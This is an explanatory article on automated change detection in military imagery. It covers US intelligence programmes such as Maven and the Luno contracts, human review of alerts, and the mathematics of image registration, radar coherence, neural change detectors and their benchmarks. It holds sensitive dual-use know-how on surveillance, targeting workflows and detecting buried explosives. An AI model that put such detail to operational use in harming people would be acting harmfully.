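# Automated change detection in military imagery and human review of its alerts

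## What change detection systems do and who uses them

Change detection means finding differences between images of the same place taken at different times. For most of the history of aerial reconnaissance, people did this by eye. Military and intelligence agencies now also use software that compares new satellite and aerial images with older ones and passes the differences to human analysts. Most of the public record concerns one user, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which serves the intelligence community and the armed forces. NGA produces maps, navigation charts and geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which is intelligence drawn from images and other data tied to a location.

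### From image to report

An invented example shows the usual sequence. A satellite photographs an army base on a Thursday. Since the last clear image, taken on Monday, fourteen trucks have parked on a gravel lot that had been empty for months. Software lines up the two images so that each pixel shows the same spot on the ground in both (registration), divides the new image into small squares called tiles, and gives each tile a change score, a number for how likely it is to have changed. Monday's image is the baseline here, but other systems use a record of normal activity, such as the number of vehicles the lot usually holds. Two tiles over the gravel score above a threshold that the operator has set, so the system passes the change to an analyst as an alert.

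The analyst compares the two images side by side. Wet gravel, long shadows or poor alignment could also have raised the score, so she first decides whether anything has really changed and then whether the change matters. She may ask for another image or check other sources for support. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking as NGA's director, said his agency always wants some corroboration before it claims a positive identification. The analyst then writes a report for the command that monitors the base, and someone corrects the official record of what stands there.

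The early steps can go quickly. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) reported that the satellite company Maxar must deliver object detections to NGA within hours of taking an image. But if the two tiles had scored slightly lower, the system would not have sent an alert, and quite possibly nobody would have opened Thursday's image.

Suppose the software scores 10,000 tiles, 20 of which contain a relevant change. The base rate, the share of all tiles with a relevant change, is 0.2%. Suppose the software flags 16 of those 20 tiles and 100 of the other 9,980. Its recall, the share of relevant changes that it flags, is 80%. Its false alarm rate, the share of tiles without a relevant change that it flags, is about 1%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 16 in 116, or about 14%. Even with a low false alarm rate, the software sends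 about six false alerts for every correct one because so few tiles contain a relevant change. Relevance depends on the customer. A mapmaker wants to know about a new road that an analyst watching for an attack would ignore.

Systems also differ in what they may do without a person's consent. With a human in the loop, nothing proceeds until a person approves it, so an analyst must approve the report on the trucks. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. It might, for example, book another satellite pass over the base while the supervisor watches. One system can use both arrangements. NGA's guide to its capabilities (2025) lists systems and collectors (the people who direct the satellites), as well as analysts, as recipients of its tip-offs and alerts. Some alerts may therefore trigger a further step before any analyst reads them.

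### Three tasks under one name

Officials and vendors use the term "change detection" loosely for at least three jobs, and a system built for one may be of little use for another.

Software can find any physical change, such as a new building, a felled wood or a widened road, by comparing two images and marking where the ground differs. It doesn't need a list of objects to do this. To monitor the number of objects at a known site, a detector trained to recognise aircraft or railcars, for example, counts them in each new image, and the change appears as a rise or fall in the count. A search for something new over a wide area starts without a known location. The software may detect objects or altered ground, but it has to cover a large territory where almost nothing of interest has happened.

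If the fourteen trucks in the gravel lot drive off overnight and fourteen others take their places, the count stays the same, but a comparison of pixels may show differences all over the lot. If engineers dig a trench beside the lot, a vehicle counter will not detect it. Neither method, used only on images of this base, will find a second column of trucks in a wood forty kilometres away.

NGA partly separates the jobs in its own documents. In its request for proposals under a contract called Luno A, NGA (2024) listed general change detection and facility monitoring as different areas of interest and named broad area search among the techniques it wanted. In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, divides the jobs differently. She distinguishes change detection from persistent object monitoring, but defines change detection as spotting deviations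 from a baseline across wide areas, which combines physical change and wide-area search. Because the term can cover different jobs, a claim that "change detection works" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which job is meant.

### Why agencies automate

NGA's main reason for automating is the volume of data. Its undated web page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, forecasts a "potential tripling" of GEOINT data over the next five to ten years as government and commercial satellite programmes reach full operation. NGA wants machines to sift the data so that analysts can spend their time on intelligence assessments. The forecast is hard to check because the page gives no starting volume, and NGA has some incentive to forecast a large number because it has budgets to defend. Jamison (2026), in *NGA Expands Access to Commercial Vendors for Satellite Data, AI Analytics*, wrote of data from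 over 13,000 satellites, which looks closer to the number of all working satellites in orbit than to the number that take pictures.

Fatigue is the other reason. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, once led Project Maven, the military's best-known effort to apply computer vision to surveillance footage. He recalled in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) that people who stared at screens for 16 hours a day got tired and distracted and missed things.

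Automation still leaves a large volume of detections to review, though. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), Whitworth spoke of millions of machine detections arriving every day, and of using more AI to sift them. Pierson writes that American analysts still scan images, identify objects and assess change largely by hand. She blames institutions more than technology for this and wants machine-first scanning to become the default, so her account is partly advocacy. However, NGA's own 2026 tender documents support her claim that manual work persists.

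### The American programmes

The table matches each programme to the tasks above, as far as public descriptions allow.

| Programme or contract | Task |
|---|---|
| NGA Maven | Finds known kinds of object, which can serve counting at known sites or wide-area search |
| Maven Smart System | None of the three itself; combines detections with other data for planning and targeting |
| ASPEN | Aims at both monitoring known sites and searching for the unknown |
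| Luno A, facility and object monitoring orders | Counting objects at known sites |
| Luno B, TrueSight order | Alerts on change in, or movement of, objects |
| Luno B, Vantor order | Any physical change, worldwide |
| NGA's call of summer 2026 | Any physical change, searched for worldwide |

The name Maven refers to two different things. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, and NGA took over its geospatial part in January 2023. *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (Defense Daily, 2023) reported that this part, NGA Maven, became a programme of record (one with a settled place in the defence budget) that November. Its models find and label objects in images and video, and NGA feeds the detections into other platforms. This is object recognition, which does not require comparing two images. Whitworth told Defense One that the military mainly uses it to find potential targets.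 Detecting anomalies was to come next, but was still largely a plan at the time of that interview. Such anomalies might be an adversary's truck in an unexpected place, or a weapons facility that is suddenly very busy or idle.

The Maven Smart System is software from Palantir that takes in detections and other data, shows them on shared maps, tracks targets and recommends available weapons. In the demonstration that DefenseScoop described, Stanley turned a point on the display into a detection with a few clicks, moved it into a workflow, and then compared courses of action against the target. The Pentagon signed a $480 million contract for the system in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. By March 2026 every US combatant command used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NGA's analysts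 also have access, which Palantir expanded under a $28 million contract that MeriTalk reported in 2025. Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the system's newer uses.

In a memorandum of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System, too, become a programme of record by the end of September, and moved its administration from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office. The effect on NGA Maven is unclear. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a book on the project, said that going by the memo's wording, nothing would change for NGA Maven, at least in theory. A former senior defence official raised a bigger worry in the same article, that the military could start to conduct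 targeting from the Maven Smart System itself, rather than drawing up targets there and handing them to people for review as before. A user could then go from an alert about some trucks to a decision to strike them in a few clicks.

In May 2023 NGA began ASPEN (the Analytic Services Production Environment for the National System for GEOINT), a five-year programme to modernise intelligence production. NGA wants it to monitor known behaviours at known locations and to search for unknown behaviours at unknown ones, using baselines of how an adversary normally acts. Accounts differ on how much AI it contains. Defense Daily called it an AI-based programme that would warn of changes in behaviour worldwide, whereas Whitworth told Defense One that it concerns imagery workflow and is "only partially based on AI."

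According to Jamison, NGA uses the Luno contracts to buy finished products from companies, such as change detection and activity analysis, rather than raw images. Luno A is capped at $290 million over five years and Luno B at $200 million. When NGA (2025) last listed its orders together, in July 2025, there were six, worth about $71 million in total. The largest, at $24.4 million, went to the satellite company BlackSky to detect objects such as aircraft, ships and railcars, and changes in them, at specific sites. Ursa Space Systems received $21 million for TrueSight.

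The order for detecting physical change came later and was worth less. In February 2026, Vantor (2026), formerly Maxar Intelligence, announced a $5.3 million Luno B order to find changes in buildings, roads and vegetation around the world. The work uses optical images and synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from a moving antenna and works at night and through cloud. NGA will use the results to update its land-cover maps. Vantor also counts objects at known sites under Luno A, so it does two of the three tasks for NGA under different orders. Vantor published no accuracy figures with the announcement.

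### The 2026 call for global change detection

NGA's clearest public statement of what it lacks is a tender called the *Foundation GEOINT (FG) Change Detection (CD) Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)*. It first appeared on 23 June 2026, though most of the trade press reported it in July. The tender concerns the agency's base layer of maps, elevation data, charts and place names, and it grew out of work on which NGA had asked industry for information in July 2024.

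The agency receives hundreds of validated requests a year to update this layer. Washington Technology's *NGA wants ideas for automatically spotting changes in its geospatial data* (2026) reported that it also maintains a list of products for more than 600 sites in 189 countries from which the United States might have to evacuate civilians. Staff decide case by case, largely by hand, where the world has changed enough to justify an update. Commercial tools can't compare anything until a user draws the area of interest, so the user must already know where to look.

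*NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* (Vance, 2026) gives the fullest account of what NGA wants instead. The software should outline changed areas and give each one's location, date, source, extent and a confidence score. It should cover the whole world, detect changes as small as 100 square metres and send notices every quarter. On request, it should also compare a chosen area over periods ranging from days to years. NGA asks the software only to show where change has occurred, so identifying what has changed is left to people or other tools.

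Quarterly notices are suited to keeping maps up to date, but the trucks on the gravel lot could arrive and leave between two notices. Catching them would require the on-demand comparison, for which somebody again has to choose the area. Even a product that met every item on NGA's list would therefore leave much of the warning problem unsolved.

It is also uncertain whether anyone will build it for NGA. The agency had no funds available when it issued the call and reserved the right to cancel it. Responses were due by 21 July, and no award was publicly known by early October 2026. Little public information has appeared since the call. Camden (2026), in *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies*, reported a 15 July request for input on future analytic tools, but NGA posted the details on a classified network.

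### Reported use outside the United States

NATO acquired the Maven system in March 2025, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). Pierson makes much larger claims about China and Israel. She writes that Chinese forces automatically track vessels and flag new construction across the South China Sea, and feed the results into command systems. She also says Israeli forces use automated change detection to point analysts to movement near known infrastructure and to changes at suspected facilities. Both claims may well be true, but her sourcing is weak. She attributes the South China Sea claims to "open-source reporting" without citing any. Her footnote for the statement that Israel has built computer vision into monitoring and target development links to NGA's page on GEOINT AI, which does not mention Israel. Several of her other references on Israel are press reports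 about the use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza, which is different from comparing images of a place over time. Neither her account nor these references give a recall, precision or false alarm rate for any Chinese or Israeli system.

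## Comparing two images of the same place

Monday's and Thursday's images of the army base would differ even if no truck had arrived, because the satellite's angle changed slightly, the sun was in a different position, and the amount of haze changed. Software has to remove as many of these differences as it can before it compares pixels, or they will obscure the trucks. It can do this with geometry and arithmetic, without a model trained on examples.

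In lecture slides on the European Space Agency's website, Bruzzone (2021) called geometric correction and registration mandatory for every method of change detection, and called brightness correction very important for optical images. Whether to filter out noise depends on the sensor, and whether to fill in missing data depends on how often the user needs an image.

### Lining up the pixels

A camera that looks straight down shows each point where a map would place it. Satellites usually look at an angle, so the tops of hills and tall objects appear shifted away from the camera. A point h metres above the level the software assumes appears about h·tan θ metres from its true position, where θ is the viewing angle measured from the vertical. At 20 degrees, the top of a 100-metre hill appears about 36 metres out of place.

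Software corrects for this with a model of the terrain's height, a step called orthorectification. Terrain models often leave out buildings, so the roof of a ten-metre barracks may still appear 3.6 metres from its true position, or about seven pixels in an image with half-metre pixels. If the next image is taken from the opposite side at the same angle, the two roofs appear about fifteen pixels apart, while the ground around them lines up. Operators can avoid most of this error by comparing images taken from similar angles, when they have the choice.

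Registration then removes the remaining shifts. Preiss and Stacy (2006) describe a procedure for radar images in *Coherent Change Detection*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. Their software first finds the single shift that best aligns the two whole images. It then cuts them into patches and finds the best shift for each patch to a fraction of a pixel. Finally, it fits a smooth surface through these shifts and uses it to resample the second image onto the grid of the first.

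An error of one pixel is enough to do damage. Suppose that a roof has a brightness of 200 and the ground beside it 50. Nothing changes between the two images, but registration leaves the second one pixel too far to the right. A row of seven pixels across a very small roof then looks like this:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
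| Second image | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | −150 | 0 | 0 | +150 | 0 |

Both edges of the roof show a false difference of 150. A real truck with a brightness of 80, parked on gravel with a brightness of 120, produces a difference of only 40, so any threshold low enough to detect the truck will also flag the outline of the roof. When the shift is smaller than a pixel, the edge pixels mix roof and ground, and the false difference equals the shift in pixels multiplied by the contrast, which gives 75 for half a pixel and 30 for a fifth. The false difference falls below the truck's only when the shift is under about 0.27 of a pixel.

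Published requirements fall in the same range. *Stage 4 validation of the Satellite Image Automatic Mapper lightweight computer program* (2017) cites a 1999 recommendation by Lunetta and Elvidge that the typical error should not exceed half a pixel. It also cites a stricter requirement from Dai and Khorram, who simulated misregistration in Landsat satellite images of North Carolina in 1998. They concluded that registration had to be accurate to a fifth of a pixel to keep the error in detected land-cover change below 10%. Most Landsat pixels are 30 metres wide, so that requirement is only a rough guide for half-metre images of trucks and roofs.

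Misregistration tends to leave thin outlines. Software can discard thin shapes, but this can also remove new trenches and fences. *Exchange Is All You Need for Remote Sensing Change Detection* (2026) describes the same spurious responses around object boundaries in methods that subtract pixels, and offers an alternative, a neural network that remained effective under shifts of 2 to 8 pixels. However, the network had trained on images with the same kind of shift, so the test doesn't measure how it would handle an unexpected kind.

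### Matching brightness and masking cloud

Haze, sun angle and camera settings can alter every pixel. A simple correction assumes that the old and new brightness of unchanged surfaces are related by a straight line, new = a·old + b, and estimates a and b from places that seldom change, such as runways. Suppose haze has brightened a dark road from 60 to 70 and dimmed a pale concrete apron from 180 to 166. Then a is 0.8 and b is 22, and the software can undo the haze by subtracting 22 from each new pixel and dividing the result by 0.8. Without the correction, an unchanged roof with a brightness of 200 would appear as 182, a false difference of 18. The method goes wrong when most of the scene has changed, as after a snowfall, because the correction then removes part of the real change.

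No correction can recover ground that a cloud hides, so the software tries to find clouds and their shadows and masks those pixels. A masked pixel should be recorded as "not seen", but giving it a difference of zero mistakenly records it as "no change". Filling the gap with values estimated from other dates carries a similar risk, because an estimate based on images of empty gravel cannot show trucks that arrived under the cloud.

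Building shadows need separate treatment because they move with the sun. A ten-metre building casts a shadow about 6 metres long when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon and about 17 metres long when it is at 30 degrees. Two images from different seasons can therefore differ over a strip 11 metres wide even if nothing on the ground has changed.

### Subtracting optical images

After this preparation the comparison itself is short. For a single band, such as a black-and-white image, the difference at position (x, y) is

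D(x, y) = I2(x, y) − I1(x, y)

where I1 and I2 are the brightness in the earlier and the later image. A large value in either direction suggests change. Image differencing was among the most common methods when Lu (2004) reviewed the field, and that review found no single method best for all cases.

Most optical satellites record several colour bands, often including near-infrared light, which healthy plants reflect strongly. Change vector analysis uses all of them. It treats the differences in the bands as the components of an arrow and measures the arrow's length:

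M = √( Σ (I2,b − I1,b)² )

Here b stands for a band, and the sum runs over all bands. Suppose engineers clear a patch of scrub for a vehicle park. Red brightness rises from 30 to 90 as soil appears, and near-infrared brightness falls from 140 to 100 as the plants go. The differences are +60 and −40, so M is about 72. If the software averaged the two bands first, these changes would largely cancel and leave a difference of 10.

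The arrow's direction helps distinguish one kind of change from another. Soil that dries and brightens might give +60 and +40, an arrow of the same length that points another way. An operator interested in clearance but not drying can keep only the arrows that point towards more red and less infrared. The length depends on how the bands are scaled, so a band with large numbers can dominate unless the software first puts all the bands on a comparable scale.

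### Why radar needs a ratio

Each pixel of a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image records the strength of the echo and its phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle when it returns. Squaring the strength gives the intensity, I, the radar equivalent of brightness.

Radar images have a grainy texture called speckle. One pixel of a field covers many stalks, stones and clods of earth, each of which returns a small wave. These waves reinforce or cancel one another depending on each object's exact distance from the radar, so neighbouring pixels of uniform grass can range from nearly black to very bright. Speckle multiplies the underlying intensity, so bright areas fluctuate more than dark ones.

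Preiss and Stacy give the standard deviation of an average over N independent pixels as the true intensity divided by √N. With nine pixels, the average fluctuates by about 30 in a field with a true intensity of 90, and by about 300 in a metal-strewn yard with a true intensity of 900. If a single threshold of 150 is applied to the difference between two dates, the unchanged yard will cross it more often than not, while a real doubling in the field, from 90 to 180, will usually stay below it.

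The log ratio, |log(I2/I1)|, compares the intensities I1 and I2 of the same pixel in two radar images. The true intensity of unchanged ground cancels in the division, so speckle produces the same spread of values on dark and bright ground. A doubling of intensity gives log 2, or about 0.69, on both. The absolute value makes a halving count as much as a doubling.

Taking the ratio of two images makes the noise uniform, but the noise is still large. Preiss and Stacy calculated how a ratio detector performs when it averages nine pixels and the true intensity changes by a factor of two. To flag 70% of the changed pixels, it must also flag 35% of the unchanged ones. Averaging 36 pixels cuts these false alarms roughly tenfold, but only if the change fills the whole window, which a tyre track does not.

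Plain subtraction is still used. In *Spaceborne SAR Change Detection and Coherence Analysis for Maritime Port Monitoring*, Erkek and Esmer (2026) compared two radar images of Tianjin Port in China. They filtered the images to smooth the speckle, then subtracted the echo strengths. They also gave a normalised formula but mapped the plain difference. The smoothing made broad patterns easier to see but suppressed isolated bright points, some of which may have been real objects. They had no records of what had happened on the ground, so they could identify only candidate changes.

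### Coherent change detection

A comparison of intensities leaves out the phase. Coherent change detection uses it, by measuring how closely two radar images agree in phase and strength across a small window of pixels:

coherence = |Σ s1·s2*| / √( Σ|s1|² · Σ|s2|² )

The symbols s1 and s2 are the values of one pixel in the first and second image. Each is a complex number, which can be pictured as an arrow whose length is the strength of the echo and whose angle is its phase. The asterisk reverses the sign of the angle, so the angle of the product s1·s2* is the phase difference between the two dates. Σ sums over the pixels in the window, and the vertical bars give the length of an arrow. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

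In a simple example, four pixels have an echo strength of 1 on both dates. If nobody has touched the ground, the phase may still shift everywhere, for example by 10 degrees, because the radar was slightly further away. All four products then point the same way, so their sum has length 4 and the coherence is 4/√(4·4) = 1. If a truck has driven over the spot, the phase differences might instead be 10, 100, 190 and 280 degrees. The products then cancel and the coherence is 0. Every echo still has a strength of 1, so the log ratio is 0 and the intensity image looks the same as before.

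A tyre or a spade has this effect because it pushes grains of soil and blades of grass in random directions by small distances. Moving a grain 8 millimetres towards the radar shortens the wave's round trip by 16 millimetres, which is half a cycle for a radar with a wavelength of 3.2 centimetres. The grains still reflect about as much energy in total, but their waves add up differently. Preiss and Stacy use a model by Zebker, which for random movement along the radar's line of sight gives

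coherence = exp( −½ (4πσ/λ)² )

where σ is the standard deviation of the movement and λ the wavelength. At 3.2 centimetres, a movement of 1.6 millimetres lowers the coherence to 0.82, 3.2 millimetres lowers it to 0.45, and 6.4 millimetres to 0.04. Other radars are less sensitive or more so, since their wavelengths run from about 1 to 30 centimetres, according to *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series* (2021).

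Real phases never cancel as neatly as in the four-pixel example. With nine independent pixels, completely disturbed ground still gives an estimate of about 0.3 on average, so it is harder to tell from ground that has only weathered. A larger window reduces this error but blurs small features. When Erkek and Esmer tried windows from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 pixels at Tianjin, the smallest kept fine structure but gave noisy values, while larger ones smoothed the noise but widened the boundaries between stable and changed areas.

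### What else lowers coherence

Coherence also falls without human activity, as when rain and wind rearrange soil and plants. Water loses coherence in less than a second. *On the Detectability of Conflict* (2020), a study of radar images from the Rohingya conflict in Myanmar, notes that dense vegetation returns a strong echo but has low coherence because its leaves and stems move between passes.

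Longer gaps between images make changes harder to detect. Preiss and Stacy cite measurements by Corr in south-east England, where farmland had a coherence of about 0.9 after three days and 0.4 after 69. Woodland had fallen to 0.4 after three days. In summer, growing crops reduced the fields' coherence to 0.2 within 35 days. A tyre track that brings the coherence close to zero will stand out in a field at 0.9 but will barely show in one at 0.2.

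The flight path matters because viewing the ground from a different angle changes the radar's distance to each stone and plant stem. The waves within a pixel then combine differently, even if the ground is untouched. Software can restore much of the match by using only the part of the radar data that both passes share, but this makes the image coarser. Beyond a certain separation, the passes share no data and the coherence is zero. Aircraft have particular trouble repeating a flight path because wind pushes them off their planned track.

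Registration must also be more precise than for a comparison of intensities, where an error of about one resolution cell (the smallest patch the radar can separate) is acceptable. Preiss and Stacy call for registration to within a tenth of a cell. By their formula, an error of half a cell lowers the coherence of unchanged ground to 0.64, and an error of a full cell lowers it to zero.

Weak echoes also cause false alarms. Smooth roads, still water and areas in radar shadow return so little energy that random receiver noise dominates, and this noise never matches between two dates. When signal and noise are equally strong, the coherence cannot exceed 0.5. *A New Maximum-Likelihood Change Estimator for Two-Pass SAR Coherent Change Detection*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, proposes a different formula to avoid these false alarms. The only support its abstract gives is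 a mention of "very impressive results" on Sandia's own data.

Sandia National Laboratories' patent *Apparatus, system and method for highlighting anomalous change* describes a different method, which calculates the mean and variance of each pixel's coherence over many passes and compares a new coherence image with that record. Low coherence would then look normal for a tree that always has it, but not for a dirt road. The operator needs a long series of passes over the same place from nearly the same path to build the record.

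### Field tests and buried explosives

Preiss and Stacy tested these methods on two grassy fields, using an aircraft radar with a wavelength of about 3.2 centimetres. Between passes, a rotary hoe broke up the soil and a lawn mower cut strips of grass. They compared the intensity ratio, the coherence, and a likelihood score that combines both by measuring how much better "changed" explains the pixels than "unchanged". The table gives recall by pixel for the hoed ground. Within each test, all scores with a recall figure have the same false alarm rate.

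| | 24 hours between passes | 2 hours between passes |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 5% | 1.8% |
| Recall, intensity ratio | 42% | Changes hard to see, no figure given |
| Recall, coherence | 23% | 30% |
| Recall, likelihood score | 71% | 68% |

Hoeing noticeably darkened the first field in the radar image, and a day of weathering had already lowered the coherence of the untouched grass to 0.45, so the intensity ratio did better than coherence there. In the second field, hoeing hardly changed the intensity, so only the methods that use phase detected it. The likelihood score did best in both fields, but it requires values for changed and unchanged ground in advance. For the first field, Preiss and Stacy took these values from the same plot they tested it on, so its 71% is probably higher than a user would get at an unfamiliar site. The 68% is based on a single strip.

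Sandia built a military system on the same principle. In *Synthetic aperture radar comes of age*, Sandia LabNews described an early demonstration that compared two radar images taken 20 minutes apart from an aircraft 10,000 feet up and three miles to the side. It showed the path of a lawn mower across a field, its operator's footsteps, and the tracks of two people walking to lunch. It also showed that the wind had moved the leaves on a tree.

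Burying a bomb beside a road disturbs the soil. Sandia National Laboratories' *IED detector developed by Sandia Labs being transferred to Army* describes Copperhead, a small radar on a drone that had been finding improvised explosive devices in Afghanistan and Iraq since 2009. The radar images the same ground at different times, and a computer on the drone processes the images in flight. Analysts on the ground check the images for small surface disturbances and pass what they find to the soldiers who destroy the bombs. Steep terrain was an early obstacle because the radar could not keep a mountaintop and a valley floor in focus together until Sandia researcher Bryan Burns wrote new algorithms for it.

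A Sandia manager called Copperhead "the most successful airborne IED detection capability out there." The claim may be true, and the Army's decision to take over the system gives it some support, but the account includes no recall or false alarm rate and comes from the laboratory that built the radar. The success is also hard to transfer to other settings, because dry roads with little vegetation keep their coherence far better than a wet meadow, and a drone can return to the same road much sooner than most satellites can.

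Even a clean result shows only that something disturbed the surface. In another of their image pairs, taken 12 minutes apart, Preiss and Stacy found wandering trails of low coherence across an open field, several ending in a larger blot. They believe grazing sheep made the trails and the blots were the sheep themselves. Nobody had recorded what was in the field that day, though sheep were there the next day. An analyst looking for people planting bombs would have had to recognize the sheep from the shape of the trails.

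### Simulated changes in terrain material

The surface material of the ground can also change without anyone driving or digging on it, as when soil gets wet or asphalt ages. In *Physics-Informed Anomaly Detection of Terrain Material Change in Radar Imagery*, Ahmed, Jelfs and colleagues (2026) tested which methods detect such changes, using only simulated images. In each of 200 trials, they generated a pair of radar images, 256 pixels on a side, and altered the electrical properties and roughness of the surface inside one compact region. They also varied the noise, vegetation and remaining registration error from trial to trial.

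Of the single methods, coherence did best by a wide margin. One measure of performance was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high, calculated at a false alarm rate of one pixel in a thousand. Coherence alone scored 0.304. A detector that looked for pixels with an unusual combination of features, including intensity and coherence, scored 0.086, and a small neural network trained on unchanged ground scored 0.014. According to the abstract, a fusion of several scores achieved the best F1, but in the paper's results the best fused version scored 0.302, no improvement over coherence alone. Even 0.304 is a modest score. A detector with equal precision and recall would get it by finding about 30% of the changed pixels, and about 70% of its detections would be wrong.

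Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that coherence scored well because the changes they inserted mainly reduced coherence. The simulation gave unchanged ground a coherence of 0.90 to 0.95, lowered somewhat to imitate natural variation, and gave changed ground 0.45 to 0.65. Real changes do not always reduce coherence. Preiss and Stacy cite examples from Rignot in which the intensity changed without a matching change in coherence, as well as the reverse. A detector that used coherence alone would miss changes that appear only in intensity, which the simulation left out.

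## Neural networks trained to find change

Subtraction, log ratios and coherence measure how much a signal has changed, whatever the cause. Rain on the gravel lot may score as high as fourteen trucks, and grazing sheep may leave the same trace as people on foot. A neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights, can learn from examples which differences matter. People mark those differences in a set of image pairs, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's change maps come close to the marked ones.

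### Comparing features instead of pixels

The basic design is the Siamese network, which passes both images through the same encoder, compares the results and produces a map of change. In *Compress-Align-Detect*, Inzerillo, Valsesia and colleagues (2025) credit Daudt and colleagues with introducing it to change detection.

The encoder slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. Depending on its weights, a filter might respond to straight edges or to rough texture. Further layers combine these responses into features, numbers that describe larger patterns on a coarser grid.

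Suppose that the encoder produced only two features, one that is high for bare gravel and one that is high for compact, box-shaped objects. Real networks use far more features, and few have such a neat meaning. Two spots on the lot might then look like this:

| | Monday | Thursday | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks have arrived | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.7 |
| Gravel has only got wet | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.0 |

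Every pixel of the wet gravel is darker on Thursday, but the features the network computes for it have barely changed. Comparing features only works if both images pass through the same weights, because two different encoders would produce different features even for untouched ground.

The network can subtract the two sets of features, as here, or stack them and let later layers compare them. *Next-Frequency Autoregressive Modeling for Remote Sensing Change Detection* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both sets with their absolute difference and a measure of how well they match locally, which helps distinguish real change from slight misalignment. A decoder then enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the original image and gives each pixel a change score p between 0 and 1.

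During training, each pixel adds a cost to a running total:

cost = −log(p) if people marked the pixel as changed, and −log(1 − p) if they did not

A score of 0.9 on a truck adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training calculates how each weight affects the total loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many image pairs.

### What the labels leave out

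The labels also determine what the network learns to ignore. If people leave shadows, haze and seasonal colour unmarked, training penalises the network for flagging them and so favours features that these effects hardly alter. This works best for effects that appear in the training images, because a network trained without images of snow has had no chance to learn to ignore it.

The same procedure suppresses real changes that the people who wrote the labelling rules considered irrelevant. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called SMART to find heavy construction in satellite images. *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, by Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, describes the programme's labelling rules. The rules counted factories, warehouses, ports, blocks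 of flats and schools as relevant, and excluded detached houses, golf courses, solar farms, stand-alone roads and car parks, and demolition without rebuilding.

Those rules suit a search for large building projects. A network that learned them well would ignore a new gravel lot beside an army base, even though the lot might be the first sign that vehicles are coming. It would also ignore new roads, which matter to a mapmaker. Which changes are relevant depends on the mission, so a customer with a different mission may need different labels and a newly trained network.

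### Measuring a change map

Suppose that 100 pixels have really changed and the network marks 90, of which 72 are correct. It has made 18 false detections and missed 28 changed pixels. Precision is 72/90, or 80%, and recall is 72/100, or 72%. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.76

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that both maps mark by the area that at least one of them marks:

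IoU = 72 / (72 + 18 + 28) = 0.61

For a single map, IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two measures rank maps in the same order. IoU is lower than F1 unless the map is perfect or completely wrong. An IoU of 0.61 in one paper is equivalent to an F1 of about 0.76 in another.

The most widely used test is LEVIR-CD, a set of 637 pairs of images at half-metre resolution, labelled for changes to buildings. Inzerillo and colleagues compared two versions of their own network, TieCD, with nine other networks. They aligned the images perfectly and ran every network twice, once with the images in their normal order and once in reverse. The table shows six of the eleven networks. It gives computation in billions of operations for a pair of images 512 pixels on a side.

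| Network | Main feature | Computation | F1 (%) | F1 with dates reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Siam-Conc | Simple Siamese network that stacks features | 40 | 87.1 | 1.4 |
| TinyCD | Very small network | 11 | 90.3 | 56.7 |
| ChangeFormer | Attention | 53 | 91.2 | 5.1 |
| TieCD-L | Attention, gives the same result in either order | 59 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| TTP | Large pretrained model | 1,720 | 91.9 | 86.4 |
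| BAN | Large pretrained model | 574 | 92.1 | 4.7 |

BAN's F1 corresponds to an IoU of about 85%. In July 2026, Gong and colleagues claimed that their network outperformed existing methods on LEVIR-CD and two other datasets. LEVIR-CD leaves little room for improvement, since ten of the eleven networks in the 2025 comparison scored between 90.3% and 92.1%.

The more worrying result is in the last column, where the dates are reversed so that a new building becomes a demolished one. BAN, the best network in the comparison, then finds almost nothing, probably because most changes in the training pairs were new buildings and it learned to find only construction. An agency that relied on it could miss a bombed hangar, and a buyer who saw only the normal F1 score would have no reason to suspect a problem. Developers can fix this by randomly swapping the order of the images in training pairs or by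 using calculations that don't depend on order, such as the absolute difference. TieCD's design guarantees the same map in either order.

### Attention and state-space models

In a basic convolutional network, each filter covers a small patch of ground. Attention lets the network use distant parts of the scene as well. For every location, it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies each location's query by the key of every location, converts the products into proportions that sum to 1, and adds up the values, weighted by those proportions. A dark strip beside one barracks may look like a new object, but if every building has a longer strip in the later image, attention can help the network recognise the strips as shadows.

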